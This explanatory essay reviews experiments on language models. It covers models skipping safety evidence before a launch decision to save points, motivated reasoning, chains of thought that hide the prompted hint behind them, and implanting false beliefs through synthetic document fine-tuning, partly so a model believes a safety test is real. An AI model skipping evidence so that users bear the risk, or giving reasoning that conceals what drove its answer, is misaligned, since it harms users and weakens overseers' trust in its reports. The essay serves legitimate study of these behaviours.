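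A flattering account of a system's motives might even improve them. According to *Load bearing sincerity on the motive reinforcement thesis*, when a model describes its motives as virtuous, the description may lead it to behave better later in the same answer, and training can then reinforce that behaviour. Like the climber's confidence, the description may be too generous at first and become accurate later. The post adds that this doesn't always work. When it fails, training reinforces the flattering description without improving the behaviour.

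Developers could find out which has happened by rewarding systems for predicting their own behaviour accurately rather than describing it favourably. If a system says it would cut corners on 1 per cent of tasks and does so on 8 per cent, the gap shows that it has misjudged itself, whatever a lie detector reports. A proper scoring rule would reward closing that gap, but the system could do that either by predicting better or by cutting fewer corners. The method can't test behaviour that appears only when a system has real power and no supervision, because developers can't safely stage that situation, and a capable system might recognise an imitation.

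## What experiments on language models show

Researchers can safely test whether a language model avoids unwelcome facts, argues towards a conclusion it already favours, or holds a false belief that someone has planted. Such behaviour might help the model reach its goal, or it might be a by-product of training. It might also be only a way of talking that the model learned from text by people who avoid facts and defend falsehoods.

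### Declining to look at safety evidence

In the moral wiggle room experiments, people avoided information that would have made a selfish choice uncomfortable. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested whether language models do something similar. In each of 900 scenarios, a model plays a professional who must decide whether to launch an AI system, such as a clinical director with a new tool for emergency triage. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and a cancelled launch earns nothing. The model can launch at once or first inspect evidence that may reveal a problem. After inspecting the evidence, it chooses whether to launch, halt or fix part of the problem.

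The scenarios cover five fields and differ in four other ways:

- The chance that inspection reveals a problem is 10, 40 or 70 per cent.
- The problem has one of four levels of severity.
- Inspection costs 0, 10, 30 or 60 points, or triggers a review that might cancel the project.
- The prompt offers a named report, mentions that one may exist, or offers only background records.

Tafveez ran every scenario five times with each of four models. When the prompt offered a named report, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96 per cent of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72 per cent, GPT-5.5 in 68 per cent and OpenAI's o3 in 48 per cent.

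Skipping the report is sometimes the right choice. Suppose that any problem would make the launch fail, and that inspection would reveal it in time to halt. If p is the chance of a problem, the expected score is 100(1 − p) − 150p for launching without looking, and 100(1 − p) minus the points deducted for inspection for looking first. Looking therefore raises the expected score only if the deduction is less than 150p, which is 15 points when p is 10 per cent and 105 when p is 70 per cent. To maximise its expected score, a model should skip a 60-point inspection when the risk is 10 per cent. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which applies only to free information.

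Raising the chance of a problem from 10 to 70 per cent increased inspection by only 13 to 21 percentage points in three of the models, although by the same calculation it should matter a great deal. Opus was already inspecting almost every time. Severity had a much larger effect. For instance, o3 inspected 15 per cent of the time when the likely problem was negligible and 89 per cent when it was most severe. However, the most severe problem was bias against a protected group, so it differed from the others in kind as well as severity.

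These results don't show whether the models were avoiding the charge for the evidence or the duties that came with it. Tafveez separated the two in a further test with 50 scenarios. Inspection was either free or carried a charge of 60 points. In some versions, a model that found a problem had to fix it before launch, and some of these versions included a warning that this might delay or cancel the project. The table shows how often each model inspected.

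| Model | Free, no duty | Free, duty that might delay or cancel the project | 60 points, no duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 90% | 32% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 18% |

Charging points for inspection deterred every model, but the duty deterred only Sonnet and o3, mainly because it put their points at risk. When the prompt kept the duty but left out the warning about delay or cancellation, Sonnet's inspection rate recovered to 96 per cent and o3's to 86 per cent. Adding a duty to the 60-point charge made GPT-5.5 and Opus inspect more often. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 33 per cent to 55 per cent with the warning and 47 per cent without it. An agent that preferred not to know would have inspected less. The duty may have made inspection look like a normal part of the job. The 50 scenarios included some in which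 models had often skipped inspection, so the percentages are useful only for comparing versions of the prompt.

o3 comes closest to strategic ignorance, and its behaviour could have been a good way to earn points. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance of finding a problem, only one such problem in ten would make the launch fail, and any finding cancels the project. Launching without looking is then worth

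(0.96 × 100) − (0.04 × 150) = 90,

while looking first is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60. Savage's reason for thinking that information is harmless was that people are free to ignore it, and here the model isn't. Its ignorance would serve the goal in the prompt without any false belief, though the system's users would bear the risk. But o3 wasn't consistent about this. In the main set of scenarios, its inspection rate rose when asking for the evidence could trigger a review and cancel the project.

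The models also gave a short explanation for each decision, and another AI model sorted the explanations by type. It classed at least 99 per cent of the explanations for skipping as weighing expected gains and losses, and none as strategic ignorance. This is weak evidence that the motive was absent, because an explanation counted as strategic ignorance only if it described not knowing as an advantage, and prompts that use points and percentages are likely to elicit talk of gains and losses.

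The models' explanations were also a poor guide to what changed their decisions. In cases where Sonnet had skipped the evidence, Tafveez raised the chance of a problem to 70 per cent. Sonnet mentioned the higher chance in more than 90 per cent of its new explanations but changed its decision in only 30 per cent of cases. In other cases, Tafveez replaced vague background records in the prompt with a possible report. This changed between 48 and 80 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, but the models mentioned it in only 20 to 68 per cent of their explanations.

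The models' talk of expected value therefore seems to reflect only partly what they do. The test of prices and duties is better evidence because it measures their behavior, and it suggests that they mostly skipped evidence to save points. However, every prompt told the model that evidence was available and how many points it would take to get, so the results don't show whether a model would notice by itself that it was missing evidence.

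### Reasoning towards a favoured answer

A model that does look at the evidence may still handle it in a biased way. In motivated reasoning, someone works towards a conclusion they already favour, stressing support for it and playing down objections. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four studies of this in American politics, using ten language models in place of the original 8,558 participants. In one of the original studies, people who read about a 2007 energy law moved towards their party's position if they expected to have to justify their party loyalty, but not if they expected to have to justify their opinion of the law.

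Pate and colleagues gave the models the same information and questions as the human participants, but no character to play. A full run of the four studies took 3,574 responses. If models reacted as people do, the versions that most increased people's support for a policy should also have most increased the models' support. The researchers compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if they match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. No model matched people closely. The highest figure in any study was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini, which scored −0.26 in another study. Seven of the ten models declined to answer so often that the researchers left them out of at least one study.

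This is evidence that models don't simply pick up human motivated reasoning from their training text, but it doesn't show that they reason impartially. A prompt can't appeal to party loyalty if the model has none, and the model might have other biases, such as a tendency to agree with the user, that these studies weren't designed to find.

Earlier studies found something like motivated reasoning when they gave models a political affiliation, or a job and a goal. This may be only imitation, since a model playing a loyal partisan will tend to argue like one. Even the imitation may be unreliable, because when Pate and colleagues repeated one of the four studies with demographic descriptions for the models to adopt, the results still didn't match those from people.

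A model may also favour an answer because the prompt suggests it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small open models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as algebra and science. Each model answered every question once without a hint, then again with hints pointing to each option in turn. The researchers hinted at an answer by stating that an expert had chosen it, putting it in the model's own earlier reply, or hiding it in a label in the prompt. They called a response motivated if the model switched to the suggested answer. For the expert and label hints, they left out responses whose written reasoning mentioned the hint.

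The researchers then trained probes, small programs that detect patterns in a model's internal numbers, or activations. A probe could partly predict a switch before the model had written any reasoning. Given one case in which the model would switch and one in which it wouldn't, the probe scored the first higher 65 to 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Another probe predicted which answer the hint had suggested. For one model with the expert hint, the probe was right 99 per cent of the time at the start of the reasoning. In the middle its accuracy fell close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and near the end it rose to 95 per cent. The model seems to return to the hint just before it answers, even though its reasoning never mentions the hint.

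An expert's opinion is evidence, so a model that is unsure has good reason to switch its answer to match. The written reasoning is at fault because it presents the answer as if the model had worked it out alone. The probes don't show that the patterns they detect cause the switch.

The models' rationalising looks like a by-product of training that rewards them for following suggestions and writing plausible arguments. Nothing in the experiment suggests that they gained by it. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that training can also lead models to rationalise conduct that their instructions forbid.

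### False beliefs that developers implant

In these experiments, a model may reach a biased answer without holding any lasting false belief. Developers sometimes want to create such a belief. For example, a model that recognises a safety test may behave better than usual, so a developer might want it to believe that it is in ordinary use. Developers may also want to replace a model's dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. In both cases the false belief serves the developer's ends, whether or not it also serves the model's.

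One way to give a language model a false belief is synthetic document fine-tuning. An AI model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat a false claim as true, and developers train a second model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model. For each claim, they used 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when they actually use 350°F. For comparison, they also tried putting each claim in a persuasive prompt and editing the model's parameters directly.

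Repeating a claim doesn't show that a model believes it, so Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model also used the claim in other tasks, defended it when challenged and represented it internally like a true statement. Direct editing mostly failed, but both the prompts and the documents led the model to use the claims in other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

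The difference between prompting a model and training it on documents appeared when researchers challenged the claim. In one test, they told the model its training had included something false and asked what it really believed. In another, a second AI model spent four turns pointing out contradictions. The prompted model often gave up the claim, while the model trained on documents usually defended it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. In a separate test on a model designed for long reasoning, extra thinking made almost no difference.

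The prompts therefore seem to have mostly changed how the model talked, while the documents seem to have produced something much closer to a belief. The internal evidence is less clear. An ordinary truth probe classed most of the false claims as true with either method. In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, then trained probes to find any internal difference between true and false claims that also held for a new topic. The table compares the results for claims implanted with documents.

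| Kind of false claim | Example | When challenged | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Usually defended | Missed all of them |
| Event the training data cover | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Usually defended | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually defended | Detected |
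| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often abandoned | Detected |

A model may still believe a claim that the probe detects. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up on this. But the claim about gravity seems to have left the model with two conflicting views. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text. Von Hippel and Trivers thought that this kind of divided mind helps people deceive others. The model had nobody to deceive, so its conflicting views are better explained as a by-product of training that contradicted what it already knew.

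Fine-tuning a model separately for every false claim is slow. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single 8-billion-parameter model to believe whatever claim appears between special tags in its prompt. They trained it on documents about up to 10,000 false claims, and before each document they put a tagged statement of its claim.

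The researchers then tested the model on claims it had never seen. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the tags. On simple questions, the rate of belief rose from 9 per cent in the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after 10,000. When challenged, the model was less likely to stand by a claim than models trained on that claim alone.

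Sutradhar and Roger also translated the models' activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". In the original model, these terms appeared much more often for false claims than for true ones. In the trained model, the counts for false claims between the tags were similar to those for true claims. This suggests that the model wasn't internally rejecting the claims while acting on them, although counting a few words could miss other signs of doubt.

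The researchers then rewarded the model for acting on claims without mentioning their source. This increased the measured rate of belief, but they warn that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the tags. The extra gain could therefore reflect a change in how the model talks rather than in what it believes.

They don't claim that the model believes tagged statements about its own situation, because they couldn't distinguish belief from going along with the prompt. That matters for safety tests, where the most useful false belief would be about whether the test is real. In their first attempts to influence that belief, the tags had no clear advantage over putting the same text in an ordinary prompt.

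In these experiments, training on a single false claim also made models worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. The model with the tags kept most of this ability, and its scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. Sutradhar and Roger also adjusted its training so that it would accept a false claim only when the prompt contained it. A developer can therefore withdraw the claim by deleting it from the prompt, but a user who argues with the model may also make it drop the claim.
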